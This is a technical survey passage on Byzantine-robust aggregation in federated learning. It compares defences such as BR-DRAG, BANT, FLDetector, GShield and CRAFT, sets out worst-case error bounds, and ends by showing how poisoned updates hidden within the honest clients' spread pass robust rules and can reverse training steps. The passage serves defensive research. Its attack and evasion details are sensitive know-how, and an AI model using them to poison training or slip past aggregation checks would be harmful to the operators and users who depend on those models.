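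Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, try to avoid this by bending deviant updates towards the server's update instead of dropping them. Their rule, BR-DRAG, also computes g₀ from root data. With x for a client's cosine with g₀, it sets λ = c(1 − x) and replaces the client's update by

vᵢ = (1 − λ) · (‖g₀‖/‖gᵢ‖) · gᵢ + λ · g₀,

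then takes the plain average of all the vᵢ. The experiments under attack use c = 0.5. At that setting, the hospital-like client in the table (x = −0.6, λ = 0.8) contributes (0.68, 0.16) instead of nothing, and the Byzantine client that sent (−10, 0) contributes g₀ itself.

At c = 0.5, the part of vᵢ along g₀ works out to (1 + x²)/2 times the length of g₀, so it is at least half that length whatever the client sends. The part at right angles to g₀ can reach about 0.65 times that length. Attackers can therefore push the model sideways relative to g₀, but not backwards. The correction makes the tolerance for Byzantine majorities plausible, but it also means that the root data determine much of every step.

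Xiao and colleagues trained image classifiers with 40 clients, ten per round, under five attacks, and BR-DRAG still converged with 60% of clients malicious. When 30% of clients were malicious and reversed their updates, BR-DRAG beat FLTrust on CIFAR-10 by 13.4% and 9.8% at two levels of heterogeneity. Those two figures are weak evidence, because the experiment section describes FLTrust as using the client's length and the server's direction, while the original rule uses the server's length and the client's direction. BR-DRAG also did better in a further test with the original scaling, but that version of FLTrust divided by the number of clients instead of the sum of trust scores, which shortens its steps.

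The same paper found that accuracy fell when the root dataset was smaller, when up to 10% of it was corrupted, or when three classes were missing. BR-DRAG with 5% corrupted root data did about as well as FLTrust with clean data. The default root dataset had 3,000 examples, far more than the "less than 100" that Cao and colleagues advertise. The amount of trusted data an operator needs therefore seems to depend heavily on the task.

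### Zeno and BANT: does the update lower the loss?

A server with trusted data can also test each update on a copy of the model. In Zeno (Xie et al., 2019), the server scores each gradient by its effect on validation loss, drops the clients with the lowest scores and averages the rest. It needs the number of Byzantine clients to determine how many to drop.

Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues (2025), in *Trial and Trust*, turn the scores into weights. Their rule BANT computes, for every client,

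θᵢ = f̂(w) − f̂(w − γgᵢ),

where f̂ is the loss on the server's trial data and γ the step size. A positive θᵢ means that the client's gradient lowers the trial loss. The client's weight ωᵢ is a running average of its share of the total improvement:

ωᵢ ← βωᵢ + (1−β) · max(θᵢ, 0) / Σ max(θⱼ, 0).

(Molodtsov and colleagues use β for the weight on the new value instead of the old one.) The running average protects an honest client whose random batch happens to raise the trial loss once. It would also protect a Byzantine client that had behaved well until now, so BANT also ignores any gradient that raises the trial loss in the current round. If no gradient lowers the trial loss, the model does not change.

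In the seven-number example, if a step of size u changes the trial loss from 1 to (1 − u)², the update 1.0 scores 1, the update 1.4 scores 0.84, and each update of 10 scores −80 and gets no weight. Without memory of earlier rounds, BANT returns 1.01, compared with an honest mean of 1.02. An update of 1.9 would also pass, with a score of 0.19. The test accepts any update that lowers the trial loss, including one that plants a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the trial data.

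BANT's convergence proof needs only one honest client per round, and the server itself can play that part with its trial data. The attackers may know everything. But the honest clients' data must be similar in the sense that

‖∇fᵢ − ∇f‖² ≤ A + B‖∇f‖², with B at most 1/12,

where fᵢ is the loss on client i's data and f the average loss. The trial loss must also be smooth and convex. The average squared gradient over T rounds is then at most

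(4n / ((1−β)G)) · D/(γT) + 6LγV + 3A + 4ζ(N).

Here G is the number of honest clients, D is how far the trial loss starts above its minimum, L is the smoothness constant and V is the variance of batch noise. The first term vanishes with time, so a Byzantine majority slows training but adds no permanent error. Heterogeneity (A) and the gap ζ(N) between the N trial examples and the distribution they come from both leave a permanent error, though the gap shrinks roughly as 1/N.

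Neural network losses are not convex, so this theorem does not cover the networks in the paper's experiments. A second rule, AutoBANT, drops the convexity condition. Its server searches for the weights that minimize the trial loss after the combined step. An error from the inexact search replaces the factor n/((1−β)G) in the bound.

Molodtsov and colleagues also report a flaw in Zeno's proof. Zeno draws a fresh validation sample every round and uses it to choose the next model, so the loss on that sample is a biased estimate of the chosen model's true loss.

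A medical experiment used electrocardiogram records from five hospitals to detect atrial fibrillation, with 100 records from a public dataset as trial data. The scores below are the square root of sensitivity times specificity. Label flipping means training on false labels, ALIE hides a shift within the normal variation of updates, and IPM sends a scaled-down reversal of the honest average.

| Rule | No attack | Label flipping, 60% | ALIE, 40% | IPM, 80% |
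|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, plain average | 0.956 | 0.262 | 0.125 | 0.197 |
| FLTrust | 0.952 | 0.952 | 0.017 | 0.061 |
| Zeno | 0.921 | 0.014 | 0.010 | 0.102 |
| BANT | 0.953 | 0.956 | 0.947 | 0.946 |
| AutoBANT | 0.953 | 0.790 | 0.892 | 0.942 |

BANT held up with four of five hospitals malicious, though less well than the table suggests. Its F1 score, which also counts false alarms against correct detections, fell from 0.830 to 0.676 under IPM. Molodtsov and colleagues attribute FLTrust's collapse to its reliance on an honest majority. This is hard to reconcile with the rule, because FLTrust never checks for a majority, it failed here with only 40% attackers, and a reversed update should get a negative cosine and no weight. A better explanation would be that the server's own update often pointed the wrong way because 100 outside records were a poor guide to direction. If so, the trial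 loss was less sensitive to the limits of the same small dataset.

Earlier methods require the server to hold a representative sample of everyone's data, which Molodtsov and colleagues argue would undermine the privacy that federated learning is meant to protect. BANT requires only that the server's data be similar to the clients' data. An update from a hospital with very different patients would still raise the trial loss, and the hospital would lose its weight in the aggregate.

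### FLDetector and the client's own past

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *FLDetector*, do without trusted data and look for inconsistency across a client's updates over time. An honest client's gradient changes between rounds mainly because the model has moved, and the curvature of the loss determines by how much. For a gradient without batch noise, Cauchy's mean value theorem gives

gᵢ(t) = gᵢ(t−1) + H · (w(t) − w(t−1)),

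where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, averaged along the path between the two models. With ten million parameters it has 10¹⁴ entries, too many to store. An algorithm called L-BFGS therefore estimates the product of H and the model change directly from stored differences between past models and past updates. *FedRecover* (2022) uses the same tool for a related job, estimating what clients would have sent if training had gone on without the attackers.

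Suppose a model has one weight, the curvature is 2, and the weight fell by 0.1. A client that sent a gradient of 1.0 last round should now send about 0.8. The mismatch is 0.03 if it sends 0.83 and 2.3 if it sends −1.5. Batch noise can cause a single large mismatch, so the server scores each client by its average mismatch over recent rounds. *FedSECA* (2024) describes a version that uses ten rounds. The server then uses the gap statistic to check whether the scores fall into more than one group. If they do, it splits the clients in two and keeps the group with the lower scores.

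*How to Defend Against Large-scale Model Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) reports that FLDetector works poorly when clients' data differ or when poisoning is widespread. The first result is unexpected, because comparing a client with itself should suit honest clients whose data are unusual but stable. One likely reason is that FLDetector applies the same H to every client, although curvature depends on the data. *When Clients Are Orchestrated* (2026) describes a newer defence that estimates H separately for each client. Neither version helps much in a network of phones where most devices take part only once.

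A malicious client can also send consistent updates. Data poisoning produces real gradients of the wrong loss, and these satisfy the mean value theorem just as honest clients' gradients do. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) confirms that FLDetector becomes ineffective when malicious updates stay consistent across rounds.

Other methods replace the curvature formula with a statistical forecast. In *Securing Federated Learning against Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks*, Gabrielli, Belli and colleagues designed FLANDERS for cases where most clients are malicious. It treats the clients' successive models as a time series and looks for anomalies. According to *How to Defend Against Large-scale Model Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, FLANDERS's forecasting matrix needs more than d² coefficients, which is impractical for networks with tens of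 millions of parameters.

All these methods need time to accumulate evidence, and the attackers influence the model during that time. *When Clients Are Orchestrated* points out that honest clients cannot simply continue training from a compromised model, and that a recovered model is still vulnerable to the next attack.

Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2025), in *GShield*, assume that no attacker is present for the first 5 to 15 rounds. During these rounds, the server records how similar the clients' last-layer gradients are to one another. Later it rejects any client whose similarity score lies too many standard deviations from that baseline. When 25% of clients flipped labels after five such rounds, the model still recognised 76.8% of the targeted class in a network-traffic dataset, compared with less than 1% under Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and FLAME. On clothing images the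 lead was much smaller, 92.3% against 88.8% for the trimmed mean. The attack-free opening rounds serve as trusted data, although Sameera and colleagues say that GShield needs no clean auxiliary data. The baseline may also go out of date as training converges, because gradients become noisier relative to their length.

### Compression as a signal

*CRAFT*, the defence in *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning*, measures how lossy compression affects each update. Two updates at the same distance from the average can compress differently if one comes from training and the other from an attack formula. The server standardises the updates, then compresses and decompresses each one with the same program. It records five numbers: the relative distortion, the cosine between the original and the result, the mean squared error, the change in the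 share of near-zero values, and the compression ratio. The server takes these measurements itself, so clients cannot report false values.

CRAFT then finds the smallest radius around any one client's footprint that includes a majority of all clients, and uses that footprint as the centre. It weights each client by 1/(1 + (2d)⁴), where d is the client's distance from the centre divided by the radius, and takes a weighted coordinate-wise median of the updates. A client at half the radius gets a weight of 0.5, and one at the full radius gets 0.06, so honest clients at the edge of the majority lose most of their influence.

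The tests used 25 clients, nine of them malicious, on three datasets with six attacks. CRAFT had the best accuracy in 7 of the 18 combinations of dataset and attack, and came within 1.7 points of the best in the others. DnC did better than CRAFT in 9 of the 18, but it needs an estimate of f. The baselines did not include FLTrust or FLDetector.

Most of these tests gave all clients the same kind of data. When the clients' class mix became more skewed, the attackers' total weight under one attack rose from 0.28% to 1.21%, still far below their 36% share of clients. Those figures do not measure how much weight unusual honest clients lost. In another test, attackers tuned the strength of a reversed update to do the most damage after CRAFT's weighting. The tuning made little difference on CIFAR-10 and a larger difference on clothing images. This was a mild test because the attackers could adjust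 only the update's strength.

### The rules side by side

| Rule | What it inspects | What it must be given | What it assumes | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum, Multi-Krum | Distances between whole updates | f; for Multi-Krum also the number to keep | Honest updates lie close together | Honest data differ widely, or colluders stay close |
| Median, trimmed mean | Each parameter's values | Nothing for the median; a bound on f for the trimmed mean | Honest majority | Only a minority holds some knowledge |
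| Geometric median | Distances from a common centre | Client weights | Byzantine clients hold under half the weight | Clients lie about their dataset sizes |
| Bulyan | Distances, then parameter values | f | n ≥ 4f + 3 | Clients are few, or honest data are rare |
| FoolsGold | Similarity of directions between clients | Clients' past updates, if it uses history | Honest clients' data differ | One attacker acts alone, or honest clients are near-duplicates |
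| FLAME | Angles and lengths | A noise level | Honest majority | Honest clients form a small separate group |
| DnC | Direction of greatest variation | An estimate of f | Honest majority | An honest minority shares a direction |
| FLTrust | Angle to the server's update | Root data | Root data resemble clients' data | The server's update points the wrong way |
| BR-DRAG | Angle to the server's update | Root data and c | Honest updates mostly agree with the server's | Root data are biased |
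| Zeno | Loss on server data | Validation data and f | Validation data represent all clients | f is wrong, or harm does not show in the data |
| BANT | Loss on server data, now and earlier | Trial data | One honest client, similar data; convex trial loss for the proof | Harm does not show in the trial data |
| FLDetector | Mismatch with a client's predicted update | Each client's history | Honest updates change predictably | Attackers are consistent, or clients rarely return |
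| GShield | Similarity compared with early rounds | Attack-free opening rounds | Honest similarity stays stable | Attackers join early, or the baseline ages |
| CRAFT | Response to compression | Compressor and weighting settings | Honest majority with similar data | Honest and malicious footprints overlap |

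## What do the robustness guarantees promise, and what do they assume?

Each of these rules depends on some assumption about honest clients, and a formal guarantee puts a number on what the assumption buys. Blanchard and colleagues used an angle for Krum. Let g be the true gradient and F the rule's expected output. Their guarantee requires

⟨F, g⟩ ≥ (1 − sin α) · ‖g‖²

for some angle α below 90°, so that the model moves downhill on average. A further condition keeps very long outputs rare. If g is the number 1 and α is 60°, an expected output of 0.14 meets the requirement, and so does 1.8. The guarantee therefore gives the rough direction of a step but no figure for how far the trained model ends up from a good one. It also leaves no room for heterogeneity, because all honest clients estimate the same g.

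### One number for the worst-case error

Most recent theory measures distance instead. *Fixing by Mixing* calls an aggregation rule F (f, κ)-robust if, for any vectors x₁, …, xₙ and any set S of n − f of them with mean x̄,

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄‖² ≤ κ · (1/(n − f)) · Σ ‖xᵢ − x̄‖², summed over S.

If S is the set of honest clients, the right-hand side is κσ², so the distance between the output and the honest mean is at most √κ times the honest clients' spread. The condition covers every set that could be the honest one because the server doesn't know which clients are honest. The condition doesn't restrict what the other f clients send.

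In the earlier example with seven numbers, the honest mean is 1.02 and σ² is 0.054. The median is 1.1, so its squared error is 0.12 times σ². The same ratio is 0.27 for Krum, 0.40 for the trimmed mean and 123 for the plain mean. A rule's κ must be at least as large as the largest such ratio over all inputs and all sets S, so we can learn little about κ from one crude attack. The plain mean has no finite κ because a single client can move it anywhere.

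No rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f). Suppose that f = 5 and that, of 25 clients, 20 send 0 and five send 1. The honest clients might be the 20 that sent 0. Their spread is zero, so any rule with a finite κ must return exactly 0. But the honest clients might instead be the five that sent 1 and 15 of those that sent 0. Their mean is then 0.25, and their squared spread is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. Returning 0 gives a squared error of 0.25² = 0.0625, which is a third of the squared spread, so κ must be at least 1/3. The same calculation with general n and f gives f/(n − 2f).

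At κ = 1/3, the worst-case error is 0.58σ. With ten Byzantine clients among the 25, the lower limit on κ rises to 2, and it grows without bound as f approaches n/2. The five clients that sent 1 are in the same position as the Welsh typists, because a server that must be safe against five colluders may have to ignore five honest clients.

### How the main rules compare

*Fixing by Mixing* derives a κ for each of the classic rules. The table leaves out constant factors, as the paper's own summary does.

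| Rule | κ, up to a constant | n = 25, f = 5 | n = 100, f = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower limit for any rule | f/(n − 2f) | 0.33 | 0.010 |
| Trimmed mean | f/(n − 2f) · (1 + f/(n − 2f)) | 0.44 | 0.010 |
| Krum | 1 + f/(n − 2f) | 1.33 | 1.01 |
| Geometric median | (1 + f/(n − 2f))² | 1.78 | 1.02 |
| Coordinate-wise median | (1 + f/(n − 2f))² | 1.78 | 1.02 |

The table leaves out constants, so the difference between 1.33 and 1.78 means little. The difference in the last column matters more because, as f shrinks, the trimmed mean turns into the plain average, while Krum and the two medians still return a central point that can be a full σ away from the honest mean. The number of parameters d does not appear in the table because σ² already sums the spread over all coordinates. A small κ therefore guarantees less for a large model, whose σ may also be large.

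A published κ can also be too pessimistic, since any number above the smallest valid one satisfies the definition. Bareilles and colleagues therefore define κ* as the smallest κ that works for a given rule. They call this an optimal notion of robustness because no smaller κ is valid for that rule, though the rule itself may still be poor. For Krum and Multi-Krum, they give upper and lower bounds on κ* rather than its exact value.

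| Rule | κ* is at least | κ* is at most | n = 25, f = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | (n − 1)/(n − 2f + 1), for odd n | (√2 + 1)² · (n − f)/(n − 2f) | 1.5 to 7.8 |
| Multi-Krum keeping n − f updates | 4f/(n − 2f), for n > 3f | (√(n − 2f) + √(2f) + f/√(n − f))² / (n − 2f) | 1.3 to 4.4 |

The earlier upper bound for Krum was 6(n − f)/(n − 2f), or 8 here, so the improvement is small. The new lower bound for Krum is more informative and comes from a simple input. Suppose 12 of 25 clients send 1 and 13 send 0, and the honest clients are the 12 that send 1 and eight of those that send 0. The honest mean is 0.6. Krum has to return a single client's update, and it returns 0 because each 0 has one more close neighbour than each 1. The squared error is 0.36 and the squared spread of the honest updates is 0.24, a ratio of 1.5. On the same input, Multi-Krum averages 13 zeros and seven ones and returns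 0.35, so the ratio falls to 0.26.

This suggests why Multi-Krum does better, but the bounds don't prove it, since the two ranges overlap. The large gap that Shejwalkar and colleagues measured between the two rules is better evidence than the theory. Multi-Krum's upper bound is also loose when there are few attackers. At f = 0 the rule is a plain average and its error is zero, yet the bound is still 1. Bareilles and colleagues find that, when attackers are few, the upper bound starts to improve once Multi-Krum keeps more than about 17% of the updates. Their proofs cover the version of Krum that counts n − f − 1 neighbours, not the original.

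### Why more training does not remove the error

Suppose honest clients send exact gradients without batch noise. Their mean is then ∇ℓ, the gradient of the honest clients' average loss ℓ, and the honest spread comes from heterogeneity alone. Let G be an upper limit on that spread at every model the training might visit. (G counted honest clients in BANT's bound; here it measures how much they differ.) The server receives the updates, aggregates them into R and takes the step w ← w − R/L, where L limits how fast the gradient can change. A standard calculation gives

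ℓ(new w) ≤ ℓ(w) − (‖∇ℓ(w)‖² − ‖R − ∇ℓ(w)‖²) / (2L).

An (f, κ)-robust rule keeps the squared error ‖R − ∇ℓ‖² at or below κG². The loss must therefore fall as long as the squared gradient exceeds κG². Closer to a minimum the gradient is shorter than the possible error, and the attackers may be able to cancel or reverse the step. Adding up the inequality over T rounds shows that

average of ‖∇ℓ‖² ≤ κG² + 2L(ℓ(w₀) − ℓ_min)/T.

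Doubling the number of rounds halves the last term but does not change κG². With κ = 1/3 and G = 0.3, training may stall at a gradient length of about 0.17. *Fixing by Mixing* proves the same kind of bound, with 4κG² instead of κG², for the model with the shortest aggregate, which is the one the server picks.

A better proof could not eliminate this floor. In the example with 20 zeros and five ones, suppose each client's number is the weight that best fits its data. The best model for the honest clients is then 0 or 0.25, depending on who is honest, but the server receives the same messages in both cases throughout training. Whatever weight it chooses is off by at least 0.125 in one of them. In general, any algorithm leaves a squared gradient of order (f/n)G² in the worst case. The floor can vanish only when G = 0, meaning that the honest clients' gradients all agree.

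Changing the optimizer doesn't remove the floor either. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L_0, L_1)-Smoothness* (Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues, 2026) studies losses whose curvature may grow with the gradient, so that no fixed L bounds it. The server rescales the aggregate to a set length before each step. The smallest gradient norm over K rounds is then at most 4κG plus terms that shrink as K^(−1/4). The paper defines κ with plain distances instead of squared ones, so its values can't be compared with those in the tables.

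The theorem doesn't fully cover practical federated learning. A small gradient does not guarantee a low loss, because a neural network can also stall at a saddle point. The calculation above also doesn't apply directly to clients that take several local steps. Computing gradients on random batches adds noise to the spread among honest clients in every round, which raises the floor unless clients average their gradients over rounds.

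### Honest clients with steep and flat losses

A fixed limit G fails even in simple problems. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, give an example with one weight w and two honest clients, one with gradient w and the other with gradient 0. Their squared spread is w²/4, which has no upper limit. Allouah and colleagues therefore let the permitted spread grow with the average gradient:

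(1/(n − f)) · Σ ‖∇ℓᵢ − ∇ℓ‖² ≤ G² + B² · ‖∇ℓ‖².

G limits the disagreement that remains at the optimum, and B limits how fast that disagreement grows away from the optimum. The two-client example satisfies the condition with G = 0 and B = 1. BANT's proof used a condition of the same form.

Under this condition, no algorithm can guarantee a bounded error unless f/n is below 1/(2 + B²), called the breakdown point. Below it, the worst-case remaining squared gradient is at least a quarter of G² · f/(n − (2 + B²)f).

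| B | Breakdown point | Most Byzantine clients tolerable among 25 | f/(n − (2 + B²)f) for n = 25, f = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 12 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 8 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 4 | no finite bound |

The proof rests on honest clients whose losses barely react to the model. In an example with 25 clients, 15 have almost flat losses, five have steep losses with their minimum at 0, and five have equally steep losses with their minimum at a distant point z. If the five clients at z are Byzantine, the right answer is 0. If the five at 0 are Byzantine, the right answer is close to z. The 15 flat clients send gradients near zero in either case, so they don't help the server tell which five are Byzantine, even though 80% of the clients are honest. Among the 20 honest clients, the average gradient is a quarter of a steep one, and the squared spread is three times the squared average. This gives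 B² = 3 and a breakdown point of 1/5, which is exactly the attackers' share. The error can be arbitrarily large because z can be arbitrarily far from 0.

The rare word from the earlier example is a realistic case of this. For people who never type it, the loss hardly depends on that word's parameters, so an attacker only has to match the few who do.

The upper bound follows from the same calculation as before, with κ(G² + B²‖∇ℓ‖²) as the limit on the squared error:

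average of ‖∇ℓ‖² ≤ κG²/(1 − κB²) + 2L(ℓ(w₀) − ℓ_min)/((1 − κB²)T), provided κB² < 1.

If κ equals its lower bound, f/(n − 2f), the condition κB² < 1 holds exactly when the fraction of Byzantine clients is below the breakdown point, and the first term matches the last column of the table. Allouah and colleagues know of no rule that reaches this bound, so in practice the guarantee fails at a smaller fraction of Byzantine clients. Krum's κ is at least 1.5 for n = 25 and f = 5, so the theorem doesn't cover Krum at B = 1. The factor 1 − κB² also slows training. With κ = 1/3 and B = 1, the bound allows for 1.5 times as many rounds as it would without this factor. Allouah and colleagues saw such a slowdown in experiments and leave open whether a better method could avoid it.

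In 2023 they also trained a digit classifier with ten honest clients, each holding images of only one digit, and added between one and nine Byzantine clients that reversed their gradients. Four robust rules, all strengthened by nearest-neighbour mixing, failed once more than a quarter of the clients were Byzantine. The formula gives a breakdown point of one quarter when B² = 2, but the match is hard to confirm because they could estimate G and B only with a heuristic. The breakdown point is also the fraction of Byzantine clients at which guarantees become impossible, and a particular attack may need a larger fraction to succeed.

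For convex losses, Allouah and colleagues show that B² = 2L_max/μ − 1 always suffices, where L_max is the largest curvature of any client's loss and μ is a lower bound on the curvature of the average loss. If L_max is ten times μ, this gives B² = 19 and a breakdown point below 5%. The true B may be much smaller, so this figure is a reason for caution with badly scaled problems but does not mean that training will fail.

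### Limiting the farthest honest client

G describes honest clients on average. Murata, Niwa and colleagues (2024), in *Simple Minimax Optimal Byzantine Robust Algorithm for Nonconvex Objectives*, instead use G_max, the largest distance of any honest client's gradient from the honest mean. Their rule, Momentum Screening, keeps an update only if at least half of all updates lie within a distance τ of it, then averages the updates it kept. In the seven-number example with τ = 0.7, the rule keeps the five honest values and returns 1.02.

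If τ is large enough that no honest client is dropped, the remaining squared gradient is of order δ²G_max², compared with δG² for the best rules under the averaged condition. Ignoring constants, screening has the smaller bound when the Byzantine fraction δ is below (G/G_max)². Murata and colleagues measured G_max at roughly one to three times G on image sets and a realistic federated dataset. Screening has the smaller bound for up to 25% Byzantine clients if G_max is twice G, and for up to 11% if it is three times G.

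The rule requires a τ that fits G_max rather than a value for f, and operators rarely know either G_max or f. Suppose 19 clients hold a random mix of images and one client holds images of a single class. To keep that client's update, τ has to be much larger than the distances among the other 19, and the rule will then also keep Byzantine updates that are equally far away.

### Bucketing and nearest-neighbour mixing

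A server can also reduce the spread before it applies a robust rule. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proposed bucketing, in which the server shuffles the clients, splits them into small groups and applies the rule to the group averages. Averaging in pairs roughly halves the honest clients' squared spread, but one Byzantine client corrupts its group's average. With 25 clients in pairs, five attackers can corrupt five of 13 groups, and with groups of three they can corrupt five of nine, which is a majority. An unlucky shuffle can also leave the honest groups' averages far apart, even when every client sends an exact gradient.

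*Fixing by Mixing* uses nearest-neighbour mixing instead of random groups. The server replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates closest to it, including itself, and then applies a rule such as Krum or the median. In the seven-number example, every honest value becomes 1.02 and each 10 becomes 4.7. Krum, the trimmed mean and both medians then return exactly 1.02. Finding the neighbours takes on the order of n²d operations, about as many as Krum.

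If the rule alone has coefficient κ, mixing brings it to at most

κ′ = 8f/(n − f) · (κ + 1).

This is a large gain when f is small. With 100 clients and one attacker, Krum's upper bound drops from 5.9 to 0.56. But for n = 25 and f = 5, the formula gives 2(κ + 1), which is worse than the bound of κ without mixing. The method is "optimal" in the sense that κ′ shrinks in proportion to f/n, as the lower limit does, but the constant 8 makes the proof uninformative in many small federations.

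The method did much better in experiments than the proof suggests. *Fixing by Mixing* trained a digit classifier on very heterogeneous data with four Byzantine clients out of 17, where the formula again gives no guarantee of improvement. The table shows each method's lowest accuracy across five attacks. Without an attack, accuracy was 98%.

| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With nearest-neighbour mixing |
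|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |

These figures slightly overstate the performance of all the methods because they record the best accuracy reached at any point in training. Mixing also did not always help. Against ALIE, the geometric median reached 92.0% alone and 81.3% with mixing. But an operator cannot choose the attack, and mixing greatly improves the worst case for all four rules.

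Neither method can get below the limit f/(n − 2f), which applies to everything the server computes from one round's updates, including the preparation step. If 20 clients send 0 and five send 1, mixing leaves each 0 unchanged and moves each 1 to 0.25. The median or trimmed mean is still 0, so the model learns nothing from the five clients even if they are honest.

### What Byzantine clients cost in training time

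The floor limits how good the model can get, but attackers also affect how long it takes to get there. Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*, prove lower bounds on both. Let V be the variance of the batch noise, D how far the loss starts above its minimum, and ε the gradient length still to be removed above the floor. For non-convex losses such as those of neural networks, the number of stochastic gradients each client must compute is at least of order

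LD · (κV/ε⁴ + V/((1 − δ)nε⁴) + 1/ε²).

(In the paper, the product of δ and a coefficient ρ takes the place of κ.) Without Byzantine clients, the first term disappears and the noise averages out over all n clients. If some clients are Byzantine, κV remains no matter how many clients take part. For n = 25 and f = 5, the terms that contain V add up to at least 0.38V, nearly ten times the 0.04V they would be with 25 honest clients. With a thousand clients and the same share of attackers, this minimum would be only slightly lower.

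Shi and colleagues also construct methods, using acceleration and variance reduction, that they describe as matching the lower bounds up to logarithmic factors. This holds for non-convex losses, but the gain is modest because the momentum method in *Fixing by Mixing* already had the right floor and leading terms, with one extra term that the new method removes. For strongly convex losses, the paper's own comparison shows that the floor is still too high by a factor of the square root of the condition number (the ratio of steepest to flattest curvature), and the noise terms by a factor of its 3/2 power.

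### When the plain average does better

All these guarantees cover clients that may send anything. A client that runs the training software correctly on mislabelled data is far more limited. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) showed in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* that the plain average can be the better choice against such clients. Let δ be the fraction of clients that are poisoned, h the mean of the honest gradients and p the mean of the poisoned ones. The average over all clients is (1 − δ)h + δp, so its error is δ(p − h). If no poisoned client's gradient is farther than A from h, the squared error is at most δ²A², even without an honest majority.

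The result depends on A being finite, which it is not for arbitrary Byzantine clients. Peng and colleagues prove that A is finite for softmax regression, a simple linear classifier. Its gradient is the input multiplied by the difference between the predicted and labelled probabilities. That difference stays between −1 and 1 even if the label is wrong, so the gradient cannot be much longer than the input. They have no proof for neural networks, but they measured A during training and found that it stayed bounded.

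The honest clients' data must also be heterogeneous enough that A is at most a constant multiple of G_max. Then a poisoned gradient is no more unusual than some honest ones, and a rule that removes unusual gradients does more harm than good. The table gives the remaining squared gradient in multiples of G_max², again without constants. FABA repeatedly drops the update farthest from the average, and centred clipping shortens each update's difference from a guessed centre.

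| Rule | Remaining error | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | δ² | 0.010 | 0.09 |
| Trimmed mean | δ²/(1 − 2δ)² | 0.016 | 0.56 |
| FABA | δ²/(1 − 3δ)² | 0.020 | 9 |
| Centred clipping | δ | 0.10 | 0.30 |

Peng and colleagues prove that no algorithm can beat the order δ² here. They trained classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with ten clients, one of which had flipped labels. When each client held one class, the plain mean was the most accurate rule, and the trimmed mean failed with neural networks. All rules fell short of training without an attack, which was partly unavoidable because only the poisoned client had examples of its class. When the clients' data were alike, the plain mean was clearly the least accurate rule in softmax regression. On mildly heterogeneous data, FABA and a clustering defence called LFighter did best.

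Peng and colleagues bound the gradient of the average loss over all honest clients, so an error confined to one class in ten can be disastrous for that class and still fit within the bound. Their result can therefore hold alongside the sybil experiment by Fung and colleagues, which seems to contradict it. In that experiment, too, each honest client held one digit, yet two clients with flipped labels were enough to ruin one class under plain averaging.

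The plain mean is therefore an option when honest clients' data differ widely and something other than the aggregation rule, such as the hardware attestation mentioned earlier, forces clients to run the training code correctly. If even one client can bypass that check and submit an arbitrary update, A has no limit and the guarantee no longer holds.

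## Why do some harmful updates pass inspection?

A bound such as κσ² limits how far Byzantine clients can move the aggregate, but they can move it much of the way to that limit without sending unusual updates. An update is not an outlier if it is about as far from the honest mean as the honest updates are. Several such updates on the same side of the mean still pull the aggregate towards that side.

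### Two clients that send 0.6

Suppose the five honest clients in the earlier example still send 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4, but the two Byzantine clients each send 0.6 instead of 10. The honest mean is still 1.02. The table shows each rule's output in both cases, with its distance from 1.02 in brackets.

| Rule | Byzantine clients send 10 | Byzantine clients send 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 3.59 (2.57) | 0.90 (0.12) |
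| Median | 1.10 (0.08) | 0.90 (0.12) |
| Trimmed mean | 1.17 (0.15) | 0.87 (0.15) |
| DnC | 1.02 (0) | 0.86 (0.16) |
| FLAME, before noise | 1.00 (0.02) | 0.79 (0.23) |
| Multi-Krum, keeping five | 1.02 (0) | 0.76 (0.26) |
| Krum | 0.90 (0.12) | 0.70 (0.32) |

Every robust rule has a smaller error than the plain mean when the attackers send tens, but none does when they send the hidden values. The hidden values move the plain mean by the attackers' share times their distance from the honest mean, 2/7 × 0.42 = 0.12. Most of the other rules do worse because they also drop or shrink honest values on the opposite side. Multi-Krum and DnC both discard the honest 1.4 because it is now the value farthest from the rest. Krum selects 0.7 because the two nearby values of 0.6 lower its score to 0.06, compared with 0.09 for 0.9. Krum makes the largest error against the hidden values even though the 0.7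 it selects came from an honest client.

Trusted data on the server would not help much here. With the trial loss from the BANT example, (1 − u)², an update of 0.6 lowers the loss by 0.84, as does the honest update of 1.4, so the two get the same score.

### An error that reverses the step

An error of 0.12 does little harm when the honest mean is 1.02, because the model still moves in the right direction, only 12% more slowly. Near a minimum, the honest mean shrinks but the differences between clients remain. Subtracting 0.92 from each honest value gives −0.22, −0.02, 0.08, 0.18 and 0.48, which have the same spread but a mean of only 0.10. Both Byzantine clients can then send −0.10, the honest mean with its sign reversed. Krum selects −0.10, the median is −0.02 and the trimmed mean is −0.01, so all three move the model the wrong way. The plain mean is 0.04, which is too small but still positive.

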